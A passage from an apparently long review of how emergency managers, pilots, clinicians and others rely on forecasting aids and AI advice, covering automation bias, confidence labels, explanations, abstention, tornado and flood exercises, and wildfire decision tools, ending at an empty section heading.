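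Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. A review of a flood response could have the same problem if it relied on a manager's memory of the screen, which is another reason to keep a record of what the forecast showed.

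### Better judgment or just less trust

Warnings and labels are meant to help people reject wrong forecasts and keep correct ones. Suppose an aid is correct in 80 of 100 forecasts and a manager follows them all. A new label then leads the manager to reject 20. If those are the 20 wrong forecasts, the label has worked perfectly. If the label has only made the manager warier in general, about 16 of the 20 rejected forecasts will have been correct. The manager would follow the aid equally often in both cases, and might also give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust.

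An accurate confidence score can still fail to improve decisions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe an earlier experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when its stated confidence was high. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases in which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. A "low confidence" label on a river forecast has the same weakness if the manager has no better source. The paper also describes research in which people's willingness to accept an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence.

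Confidence scores from different AI systems may not be comparable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. On one type of question, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were asked, for example, which element lies midway between boron and fluorine. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

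When the players and the AI systems disagreed, picking the answer with the higher score worked little better than chance. Teams rarely gave the scores as their reason for a decision, and when they did, they were right 52% of the time. Different people had built the 16 AI systems, and nobody had put the systems' scores on a common scale. A county with two flood models could have the same problem. Until someone checks both models against past floods, a flood may be less likely when one gives an 80% chance than when the other gives 60%.

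Some results are more encouraging. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to answer 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, and finally with one of six extra features, such as an explanation or a confidence level. Accuracy rose significantly among the 18 participants who saw confidence levels. But the extra feature always came last, so the improvement may have come partly from seeing the question again. Also, 78% of the answers the AI gave were correct, so participants could have raised their accuracy by following it more often.

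### "I'm not sure"

Hedges convey confidence in words instead of numbers, and the best evidence on them comes from a puzzle task used by Poelitz and colleagues. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the AI can see the available pieces. The person describes a piece, and the AI picks one and reports what it has done. If the person asks for "the pink piece" when there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one and still report success.

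The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked whether the AI had picked the intended piece and what they would do next. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and their ratings separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. After the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

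People's judgment did improve, but the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed the hedges. They also tested hedges based on the AI's estimate of its uncertainty. Given one right move and one wrong one, that estimate would be higher for the wrong move only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

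They also found a reason why the estimate was so poor. The AI's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, as it should, but barely rose when similar pieces were available, even though similar pieces increased errors from 19% to 50%. Similarly, the spread of a river ensemble doesn't reflect an error that all its members share. Newer AI models may estimate their uncertainty better. Before adding any hedge to a forecasting aid, a developer can test this by checking whether errors in past floods were larger when the hedge would have appeared.

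A warning that appears on every forecast can't pass that test, though it may still make people more cautious. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people accepted fewer of an AI's answers when it used phrases such as "I'm not sure", but did not become more accurate.

### Explaining a forecast

Explanations often make people more willing to follow advice. Poelitz and colleagues describe research in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' results are hard to use here because their paper contradicts itself. According to its summary, text explanations significantly improved performance. One passage in the results attributes the improvement to visual explanations instead, and another reports that visual explanations made no significant improvement.

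In the trivia tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But the qualities that led players to choose an explanation were mostly different from those that accompanied correct answers. Players favoured quotations and wording close to the question's, while correct answers more often came with coherent reasoning and signs that the system had understood the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the better explanations may have come with easier questions.

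Of the 2026 experiments, Alper's is the closest to emergency work. Alper tested explanations of wildfire spread predictions on 48 emergency managers and response specialists. One type, called SHAP, estimates how much each input, such as wind speed, raised or lowered the model's prediction. With SHAP explanations, participants' trust scores rose by an average of 27.4% and their decision times fell by 18.6%. Explanations beyond a certain level of complexity reduced trust.

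Alper's abstract reports no test of trust in wrong predictions and no measure of whether the decisions were correct, so the results are not evidence that explanations made anyone safer. A commander who decides 18.6% faster may have understood the map better or stopped checking it, and trust would rise in either case.

A test could settle this by including some maps that show too small a fire because the model used too low a wind speed. If the explanation displayed that wind speed, a participant who had just heard a higher reading from a lookout could spot the mistake. An explanation that only listed wind as the most important input might make the wrong map more convincing.

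### Admitting where an aid fails

Disclosing an aid's weakness can raise trust in it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that was unwarranted.

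Given this result, officials who see an unexplained miss may abandon a forecasting aid that is still better than their alternatives, and an explanation could prevent that. In LeClerc's road-salting game, too, students who started with inaccurate forecasts kept their distrust after the forecasts improved. But a supplier who explains that a river model "can underestimate extreme rainfall" may reassure a county more than warn it, because the explanation gives the county a reason to excuse each miss and no better idea of which forecast to doubt.

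A disclosure might work better if it appeared only when the failure it describes was relevant to the current forecast. For example, the screen could show that today's rain is heavier than any in the model's training data and that past forecasts in similar conditions were too low by three feet on average. The user would then know which forecast to question and whether it might be too high or too low. The camouflage experiment tested a general explanation of errors, so it doesn't show whether a specific warning like this would help.

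### Answering before seeing the advice

Another proposed safeguard is to make people write down their own judgment before they see the aid's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this procedure with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

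The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all the trials counted and the cadets in 3.9%, but those totals include trials in which the advice was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the public followed the advice about 18% of the time when it was wrong, and the cadets about 8%, less than half as often.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The researchers say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 516 trials, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions would produce only about 524 in total.

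The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. Their military training may have helped, but they were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the public's 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

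The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the matched public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. They interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it shows only that a claim about testing influenced the cadets, not that they could tell which advice was right. An untrue claim from a supplier might have influenced them just as much.

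Participants in the diabetes experiment also answered alone first. The table shows what happened to their answers after they saw the AI's suggestion but before any of the extra features appeared.

| First answer and what followed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and stayed right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right, but changed to wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong, but changed to right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong, and stayed wrong | 281 | 264 |

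People abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected only 200 of their 481 wrong ones (42%) when it was right. Committing to an answer first did not make them good judges of the advice, since they followed it both too much and too little within a single session. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, still well below the AI's 78%.

The trivia players did much better. They kept 98% of their correct first answers. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%, partly because they often had no confident answer of their own and took one from an AI. They had years of experience at the game and could discuss the choice with teammates.

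Even so, when one of the two AI systems repeated their own wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. A manager who has written down an expected crest of 20 feet might react the same way if one model forecasts 20 feet and another forecasts 27. Agreement with the first model would feel like confirmation, though both figures may be based on the same rainfall forecast.

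None of these three experiments compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so they can't show whether the procedure helps. Recording the first answer does let an agency check later whether the aid changed a decision. The procedure probably does little to prevent omission errors, because a duty officer has to suspect a flood before writing down how high the river might rise, and on a quiet night the officer may be relying on the aid for the first warning.

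### When the aid declines to answer

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention by substituting decisions that people made without an aid for the cases where the aid gives no answer. This assumes that people make the same decision after an aid declines to answer as they would with no aid at all, but two experiments found that they did not.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The cameras often trigger when no animal is present, and distant animals can be hard to see. An AI classified the photographs and deferred to people on those it was least able to classify reliably. Each participant viewed 80 of these deferred photographs and judged whether each contained an animal. Participants saw no message about the AI on 20 photographs, a notice that it had deferred on 20,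 its prediction on 20, and both the notice and the prediction on 20.

Participants were significantly more accurate when they saw the notice without the prediction. The notice marked the picture as difficult, which may have led them to look harder. The prediction could mislead them and offered little benefit, since the researchers had chosen pictures on which the AI was right only half the time. A flood forecast that an aid withholds may be more informative than those predictions. For instance, if an aid hides a forecast that is wrong in four cases out of ten, the manager could be left to rely on something less accurate.

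In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a more complicated kind of abstention, in which an aid answers some questions about a case and declines others. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition needed a different treatment.

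The clinicians treated the first three patients unaided. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each condition. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

For conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's scores. Hiding the scores recovered part of this lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message that the AI had deferred left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians did without AI. This effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

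They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each of them had to tick a box before starting to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. The experiment also favored the aid, because the researchers used the patients' actual diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. In real use, an aid would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong, so it would leave some wrong scores on the screen and hide more of the correct ones.

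The two experiments are compatible. Participants in the wildlife experiment had one question to answer per photograph, and the notice drew attention to it. The clinicians had three questions per patient and could see answers to some of them, which may have drawn attention away from the missing ones. A flood map is more like the hospital case. If it shows forecasts for only eight of nine rivers, a manager may concentrate on those eight, particularly if two of them are red and the ninth is grey.

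Missed floods also cost more than false alarms, so an aid that makes people more accurate can still leave them worse off. Take the town whose barrier costs $200,000 and prevents $4 million in damage. If replacing bad forecasts with a notice saved the town from putting up ten needless barriers but caused it to miss one flood it would otherwise have prepared for, it would make nine more correct decisions but lose a net $1.8 million.

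The obvious remedy is to show the explanation in place of the missing forecast, such as "No forecast for this gauge. This does not mean low risk." The clinicians' experience suggests that stating this once, during training, isn't enough. To test cheaply whether repeating it on the screen during a flood would be enough, an agency could give its staff the same map with different notices and ask which places they would call first.

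### From the laboratory to a record flood

The results of these experiments depend heavily on how often the aid failed. The flight aid failed on 12% of events, the diabetes AI failed on 22% of questions, and the wildlife AI was wrong on half of the selected pictures. Frequent mistakes keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A flood aid might forecast ordinary high water correctly for six years before a storm outside its training data occurs. By then, staff could be less vigilant than people would become in an hour-long laboratory experiment.

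The best remedy these experiments found was practice with quick feedback. Over successive rounds of the trivia tournaments, teams got better at choosing between two AI systems that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. They had hundreds of questions to practise on and learned within minutes whether they were right. Major floods are also too rare for a manager to learn this way. Replaying old floods with the forecasts the aid would have given might provide some practice, though few of those floods would be extreme.

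Other differences could make managers more careful than the participants. The students lost nothing if they missed a gauge, and the clinicians were not treating real patients. Emergency managers fear missing a flood and usually have longer than ten seconds to think. They can phone a forecaster or send someone to look at the river. But they may also have slept badly and have several other decisions waiting, which would make them less likely to check.

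Managers in a real flood also have weaker evidence against a bad forecast than the students had. The students knew their gauges were perfect, so following an instruction that contradicted them was plainly a mistake. No instrument can show managers how high a river will be three days ahead. An upstream gauge may be broken, and a second model may have used the same rainfall forecast as the aid. It will therefore be harder for managers to tell when an aid is wrong, and for reviewers to say when the managers should have known.

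The finding most likely to hold for floods and fires is that people overlook what an aid doesn't flag, because it has an ordinary cause. People have other things to do and stop looking. The rates of 41% and 65% come from the flight task and shouldn't be used to predict how often a county will make the same mistakes. A county that adopts a flood aid should keep at least one scheduled check, such as phoning an upstream rancher every three hours during heavy rain, whether or not the aid has raised an alarm.

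## Simulated emergencies with working professionals

Experiments with one person at one screen leave out most of the work around a forecast in a real emergency. In a flood, for example, a duty officer might phone an upstream rancher and weigh the rancher's report against the forecasting aid. Someone must then brief the county judge, answer a reporter and decide whether to close the low-water crossing before the next forecast arrives. Exercises include some of this work by having several people do their usual jobs in the same simulated emergency.

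### Three rooms in Norman

At the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, NOAA tests new forecasting products with the people who would use them. One product, Probabilistic Hazard Information from the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), gives the chance that a storm will produce a tornado, damaging wind or hail, or lightning in the next hour. The chance appears on a map as a coloured plume ahead of the storm and can change every two minutes. For severe thunderstorms, a program outlines the storm, and a forecaster sets how the probability rises or falls along its path.

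The experiment hosted more than 40 emergency managers between 2016 and 2019, according to NSSL's *What have we learned?*. They worked for cities, counties, states, hospitals, utilities and federal agencies, and most had over ten years' experience.

LaDue, Karstens and colleagues describe the 2016 set-up in *Temporal and Spatial Aspects of Emergency Manager Use of Prototype Probabilistic Hazard*. Nine forecasters, 11 managers and three broadcasters took part over three weeks. The forecasters issued probabilities from one room. In a second room, the managers made the decisions they would make in their own jobs, such as when to sound the sirens. A broadcaster in a third room ran a mock television station that the forecasters and managers could watch, and those two groups could exchange messages in a chat room. Some storms were live, and others were past storms replayed at their original speed.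 The researchers observed, collected the managers' logs of their actions and led a discussion afterwards.

### Acting on a changing probability

The managers watched closely whether the probabilities were rising or falling. But *2019 Experiment Summary* (Berry, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that, depending on the circumstances, they based their decisions first on when the storm would arrive and then on how severe it would be. It gives the example of a university dormitory that needs 18 minutes to move its students to the lowest floors, which is longer than a typical warning allows.

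Suppose a storm is 25 minutes from that dormitory and has a 20% chance of producing a tornado. Ten minutes later the chance may have risen to 50%, but the students will then have 15 minutes for a move that takes 18. The manager has to start the move while the chance is still 20% or accept that some students will be on the stairs when the storm arrives. An experiment that asks people to make a decision based on a probability, without time pressure, can't reveal this problem.

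Managers also acted differently on the same probability. NSSL's *What else have we learned?* draws on discussions with 23 managers in 2018 and 2019. One described leaving the sirens off at 50%, then sounding them the next time the chance was 50%, and asked the group how to make sense of that. The manager may have been inconsistent, but may also have had a good reason, such as a storm that was closer or a probability that was rising instead of falling. The managers in 2016 gave a reason of this kind when they said they might act on a 30% chance of fairly weak wind if a large outdoor event had tents up, but wait for 60% on another day. The cost-loss rule supports acting at a lower probability when tents are up, because the same wind would do more damage.

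The managers' main complaint, which they made frequently, was that the hour before a storm was too late for most of the decisions they make in real life. By then, a school has opened and a hospital's staff are on the road. In 2019, the researchers added forecasts that began up to four days ahead, including a map of the four-hour window in which severe weather was most likely. A hospital manager who saw from the map that storms were likely at shift change could call the next shift in early.

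This complaint is probably the most useful result of the series. Interviews had already taken place before the managers came to Norman, but only repeated simulated storms showed that a product they liked covered the wrong hours. The developer of a river forecasting aid could make the same mistake by perfecting the display for the last six hours before a crest, even though the county has to book buses the day before.

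### A tornado report from Twitter

One of the 2016 cases replayed a storm that crossed northern Alabama on 31 March. At 7:33 p.m., a county manager wrote in the chat room that law enforcement had reported a tornado on the ground in Ardmore. By 7:34, the report had reached the forecasters and the manager was sounding the sirens. At 7:37, someone wrote that law enforcement had only been repeating something they saw on Twitter.

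In the real event, the official warning described the tornado as observed and confirmed by law enforcement. The radar was less alarming, because the storm's rotation had been stronger half an hour earlier. The managers all said this case was typical of their work, with weather on the edge of severe and a lot of confusion about what is happening.

Unlike the gauges in the flight experiments, the independent source at Ardmore was wrong, and it sounded more reliable each time somebody passed it on. Checking the aid against a human report is still worthwhile, but the manager needs to ask who saw the tornado. Sounding the sirens before getting an answer may still have been right, because a real tornado would have left no time to ask.

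An AI aid that automatically takes in public reports could worsen this kind of confusion. A rumour could raise the forecast probability, and an official who had heard the same rumour would then take the forecast as confirmation.

### What people pass on

In both 2015 and 2016, participants in every week asked for a box, missing from the product, where the forecaster could explain the probability in words. By the end of each week, the forecasters were using one to describe where the storm was, how it was changing and what they thought of it. One manager said that the forecaster's comments "either defends or discounts the probability". Another said that without the forecaster there would be "only" the automation to go on. When several storms threatened one area, managers could see from the comments which storms mattered most.

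The request came up every week, from different people, which makes it stronger evidence than a preference on a questionnaire. AI aids that reach counties directly, such as Flood Hub, would have difficulty meeting it because they have no forecaster to write a note for each gauge. Software could generate a note, but the managers valued the box because it contained a judgment from someone who could disagree with the automation.

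Managers wanted the probabilities for themselves but did not want to pass them on to the public, their colleagues or their bosses. They feared that people who had to interpret a number would be less likely to take shelter. Of the 20 managers NSSL asked, 19 preferred probabilities combined with text, partly so that they would have text ready to forward. In 2019, a bilingual broadcaster left the probabilities out, worried that Spanish-speaking viewers would not understand them.

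This caution may suit public warnings, but it is risky when the manager's boss is the one who orders the evacuation. A forecaster could state a 15% chance of flooding, and the manager could read it correctly but tell the county judge only that flooding is possible. Experiments that test each reader separately would find nothing wrong with the forecast or the manager's reading of it.

### More confident, but were they right?

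After using the product, 18 managers gave it an average rating of 6.72 out of 7 for making them more confident in their decisions, and 19 gave it an average of 6.84 for usefulness. These ratings don't show that the decisions were better, because a manager who sounded the sirens too often, but with less hesitation, could have given the same ratings. LaDue and colleagues report that participants would have liked to see how accurate the forecasts had been during the week, so the managers were rating a product whose accuracy they didn't know.

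Their ratings may also have been high because of who they were and who was questioning them. In 2018, more than 50 managers applied for eight places, so those who came were keen. On average, they described themselves as good with numbers and preferred numbers to words. They were guests of the laboratory that had built the product, and its researchers asked the questions. A part-time director who also runs the county's IT department might have rated the product lower.

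Even the favourable ratings conflict with what managers said, which suggests that people can find a probability easy to read without knowing what it refers to. Eleven managers rated the various probabilities very easy to interpret, averaging 1.36 on a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 5 (extremely difficult). But in the discussions, managers frequently asked what a fluctuating probability meant and how they could know what the forecaster meant by it. In 2016, some had been unsure what area the probabilities covered.

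The choice of storms also limits the results. The cases replayed in autumn 2019 included a violent tornado that crossed Alabama and Georgia and a major outbreak in Ohio. A manager who has travelled to Norman for a week of storms expects one every afternoon and watches the screen for it, so the exercise can hardly test for omission errors on a quiet night.

LaDue and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, people in a simulation know that no one is going to die, though the team thought that pressure from the managers and broadcasters made the forecasters take it more seriously. Second, each decision changed what the other rooms did next, so three groups who began with the same storm soon faced different situations, which made their decisions hard to compare. In 2017, LaDue, James and colleagues (2018) also had researchers take notes while only two forecasters and one manager worked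 a case, which makes it easier to follow a decision from one person to the next.

In a separate 2019 experiment, the testbed checked forecasters' probabilities against what happened. Ten forecasters issued practice flash flood warnings and gave each a probability of minor and of major flooding. Berry and colleagues report that these probabilities were generally too high, though less so than in 2018. Managers who felt more confident because of such numbers would have been somewhat overconfident.

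The same forecasters often warned earlier with the new tools. In replays of past storms, they gave an average of 30 minutes' more notice of the 2018 flood in Ellicott City, Maryland. But they could guess that the researchers had picked the case because something happened, a hint the forecasters on duty in 2018 didn't have.

### Ninety-eight players and one gate

Games lack most of this realism but make decisions easy to score. *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) describes a 15-minute game played at a European geosciences conference. Most of the players were researchers and professionals in hydrological forecasting and related fields, and 98 handed in complete answers.

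Each player had 30,000 tokens and controlled a gate that could divert a river onto farmland. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to the farmers. If the player left it closed and the river rose above 3.9 metres, the town flooded and the player paid a fine of 7,000 tokens. The gate was worth opening, by the cost-loss rule, when the chance of a flood was above 29%.

The players faced six forecasts and learned after each decision whether the river had flooded. In this first game they saw the expected level, a margin of error and the chance of flooding. They then played again with a new purse and the same six forecasts in a different order. This time they saw only the expected level for the first four forecasts, and the expected level and a margin of error for the last two.

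| Forecast level | Chance of flooding | Opened the gate, chance shown | Opened the gate, chance hidden | Did it flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m ± 0.07 | 10% | 6% | 83% | No |
| 3.89 m ± 0.25 | 48% | 79% | 86% (margin shown) | No |
| 3.71 m ± 0.16 | 13% | 7% | 62% | No |
| 3.52 m ± 0.51 | 24% | 44% | 10% | No |
| 3.58 m ± 0.37 | 20% | 24% | 12% | Yes |
| 3.94 m ± 0.61 | 53% | 95% | 91% (margin shown) | Yes |

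The percentages in the last row follow from the total number of times that players opened the gate.

The third and fourth rows show most clearly how a single forecast level can mislead. A forecast of 3.52 metres looks safer than one of 3.71, but its margin of error is so wide that a flood is nearly twice as likely. Players who saw the chance of a flood opened the gate more often for the 3.52-metre forecast, while players who didn't see it opened the gate more often for the 3.71-metre one.

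Ramos and colleagues counted a decision as optimal if it turned out well. By that standard, players were wrong to open the gate at a 48% chance of a flood, because none came, and wrong to keep it closed at 20%, because one did. The county managers showed the same outcome bias in the questionnaire. Judged by the 29% threshold instead, players made the right decision 82% of the time when they saw the chance of a flood and 68% of the time when they didn't.

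Tokens are a worse measure of judgment because six rounds are too few for good decisions to outweigh one unlucky flood. In the second game, 72 of the 98 players finished with fewer tokens than in the first, and the average loss was about 3,000 tokens greater. But a player who followed the cost-loss rule perfectly would have lost 11,000 tokens, slightly more than the average player lost in the first game. Of those, 7,000 would have been lost to the flood that came when the forecast chance was 20%.

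The order of the games is the main weakness. Everyone saw the probabilities first, and the second game opened with a flood when 88% of the players had the gate closed. Some of the 83% who opened it in the next round were probably reacting to that loss. Fear of another flood can't explain the whole difference, though, because only 10% opened the gate in the round after that.

Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013) reports that 80 hydrologists later played a version of the game and also took better actions, at lower cost, when they had probabilities. They again played without uncertainty information second, so this result supports the original finding but has the same main weakness. Having half the players play in reverse order would have fixed it.

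### What players paid for a forecast

Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*, used a similar game to find out how much people value a forecast. The game also included deliberately wrong forecasts, which few exercises do. They analysed the answers of 129 players, mostly academics and mostly with less than five years' experience.

Players began with 20,000 tokens. Protection cost 2,000 and an unprotected flood cost 4,000, so protecting made sense when the chance of a flood was above 50%. In the first round, everyone made five decisions using forecasts that showed a range of possible rises in the river. The researchers had made a third of the sets of forecasts too high and another third too low, without telling the players.

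Some players seem to have noticed that their forecasts were too low. Eleven players had forecasts that were too low for a river that flooded only once, at the end of the round. The middle of their forecast range missed that flood, but about three quarters of them still bought protection. They may have learned from the earlier decisions that the river kept rising higher than forecast, or they may have been cautious.

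Players also minded missed floods more than false alarms. Some players who received forecasts that were too low rated them "very bad", but nobody who received forecasts that were too high did. This may be because a flood cost twice as much as protection.

Between rounds, the researchers auctioned enough new forecasts for about 30% of the players. The average bid was 4,566 tokens, or 32% of what the players had left. Nine players bid 10,000 or more, although a player without a forecast could have bought protection for every decision in the second round with 10,000 tokens.

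In that round, players with forecasts spent 1.2 times the minimum possible, and players without them spent 3.1 times the minimum. The buyers were not a random group, but skill doesn't seem to explain the gap. Everyone who did badly in the first round and then bought a forecast did well in the second. Of the 59 players who did well in the first round but had no forecast in the second, 57 did badly in the second.

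The gap still overstates what a county could expect, because the comparison was with no forecast at all and the forecasts were unrealistically good. The river always ended up within the middle half of the forecast range, which would happen only about half the time with a calibrated forecast. Even so, buyers paid on average about 1,000 tokens more than the forecasts saved them, and none of the six winners had bought one. A county that uses an aid for years would spread the price over more decisions, but its forecasts would be less accurate.

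The players judged their own decisions fairly accurately, in that those who thought they had done well had generally wasted the least money. They could tell because they had seen every outcome and counted their tokens. The testbed managers had asked for that kind of feedback but didn't have it, so their confidence is harder to interpret. Players who rated their forecasts highly also tended to rate themselves highly, which led Arnal and colleagues to suggest that decision makers may credit or blame the forecast for their own choices.

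### Wildfires and a bridge in Hawaii

*Information search and decision making in computer-based wildfire simulations* (Drews, Siebeneck and Cova, 2015) found that incident commanders strongly preferred to recommend evacuation, even when it might lead to a worse result than the alternatives. A researcher who counted how often commanders recommended evacuation when a forecast map advised it could mistake this preference for trust in the map.

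Agencies run most exercises to improve their plans, not to test a forecast. Boise State University's *Strengthening Wildfire Preparedness* describes tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an emergency around a table, in Ashland, Oregon, and Ada County, Idaho. A fire behaviour program called FlamMap simulated the fires, and the participants worked out when they would have to make each decision and what they would tell residents. The exercises were good practice for finding trigger points. But because FlamMap created the fires, its maps were correct by definition, and participants did not have to judge whether to believe them.

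A flash flood exercise from May 2026 comes closer to testing that doubt. *In Their Shoes* (Huang, van Werkhoven and DeBree, 2026) is set in Hanalei, a small town with one road out, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Participants at a conference for developers of water forecasting tools split into groups of forecasters and emergency managers. Each group of forecasters decided whether to issue a warning and secretly passed its decision to a paired group of managers, who then had to choose whether to close the bridge, prepare to evacuate or evacuate. All the groups revealed their decisions at the same time.

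The participants received patchy and contradictory information. At one stage, no forecasts were available. At 9 p.m. on the Saturday, the written outlook listed showers as nearly certain and mentioned heavy rain in the mountains, but the forecast for nearby Princeville was 0.20 inches in 12 hours. At midnight, the Princeville figure was missing. At some points, a "wildcard" gave the managers information that the forecasters didn't have. The exercise's dates match those of a real flood that struck Hanalei in April 2018.

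Huang and colleagues designed the session to give developers some experience of the job, not to measure how well people decide, but its structure would also suit a study. Every pair receives the same material at the same times, so researchers could compare the pairs' decisions more easily than at the testbed. The written notes would show which source each group believed.

The Hanalei exercise used conventional weather and river models, and the flood games used invented forecasts. The testbed's automated storm outlines were the closest to an AI aid, but a forecaster was always there to explain the probability. To see what managers do when nobody can explain it, an agency could run the Hanalei script with an AI forecast in place of the rainfall figures and with no forecasters present for half the groups.

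## What surveys and interviews say about use in agencies

Few exercises have tested AI forecasts with working officials, so most evidence about how agencies use forecasting aids comes from asking people what they did. Much of this evidence concerns US fire managers, because federal policy requires them to use formal decision software on long-lasting fires. Most of that software isn't AI, but managers' reasons for following or ignoring it could apply equally to an AI aid.

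### Deciding first and writing it up later

Agencies usually use WFDSS, the federal system that includes FSPro's probability maps. Each decision document lists what the fire threatens, the objectives, and the chosen course of action, with the reasons for it and its estimated cost.

For *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)*, Fillmore and Paveglio (2023) interviewed 46 employees of the Forest Service's Southwestern Region who had WFDSS accounts. The interviewees considered the program efficient for sharing information about a fire and for documenting why managers had chosen a strategy. But few could operate it well, and a shrinking group of skilled users, known as drivers, did most of the work of running it.

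Rapp (2020), in *Wildfire decision support tools*, interviewed 27 fire managers and fire weather specialists across the country and found that managers may use fire models but that the models "do not dictate decisions". Technical specialists on the incident team tried to use their expertise and working relationships to make up for unreliable results and for colleagues' reluctance to use good ones. Teams also used the models to plan tactics and explain those tactics to one another, especially to the operations staff who direct the crews.

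A review by Rapp, Courtney and colleagues (2026), also titled *Wildfire decision support tools*, covers 27 papers on how practitioners use such software, nearly all from the United States. Several describe analysis that came after the decision. Staff on a busy fire had too little time to keep WFDSS up to date, and managers relied on experience when its results came late. One of the 27, a 2020 study by Noble and Paveglio, found that managers used WFDSS most often to justify and document decisions they had already made.

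### The Risk Management Assistance dashboard

The Forest Service created its Risk Management Assistance program in 2016 to improve decisions on large fires and reduce the danger to firefighters. In 2017 and 2018, teams of experienced officials and analysts travelled to fires to advise on strategy. A free public online dashboard has since replaced the teams. Its maps show how difficult each piece of ground would be to work on, where dead trees might fall on crews, and how long it would take to reach a hospital. Another map, of potential control locations, uses machine learning to estimate where crews would be likely to stop a fire, based on where past fires stopped and on features such as roads and ridges.

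For *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had worked on fires in 2021. They received 94 usable responses, 58 of them complete, covering 69 fires. They also interviewed 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022, one in a remote mountain range in New Mexico and one in Oregon that forced the town of Oakridge to evacuate.

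Most survey respondents agreed that the maps were accurate, easy to interpret and relevant to their decisions. Just over half had used them to frame a WFDSS decision. Interviewees said they used the maps to explain to local people and incoming teams why crews were not attacking a fire at its edge.

One official with authority over fire strategy said the biggest challenge with maps of difficult ground and control locations was getting people to believe them. When the maps favoured a wide boundary around a fire, teams tended to replace it with lines chosen from local experience, and the fire then burned over those lines or never reached them. But a member of an incident team recalled crews succeeding where the maps had indicated they would fail, probably because the weather or the season had changed. Both could be right, because the maps assume fixed conditions instead of using the day's weather.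 A team that ignores them after rain may be making good use of newer information.

Respondents trusted the maps more after seeing a fire's final outline match them. A match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because if commanders followed the map's recommendation on where to send crews, the crews' work made the fire more likely to stop there. The map might still be right, but checking it properly would also require looking at fires where crews worked along a different line.

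The favourable ratings probably overstate how well the dashboard works for fire managers in general. Beeton and colleagues couldn't calculate a response rate, and they say their sample probably leaned towards early adopters. Someone who had opened the dashboard only once had little reason to answer 33 questions about it. The researchers also wrote the survey with the program's leaders and consulted them on when enough people had answered.

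### When a tool only confirms the plan

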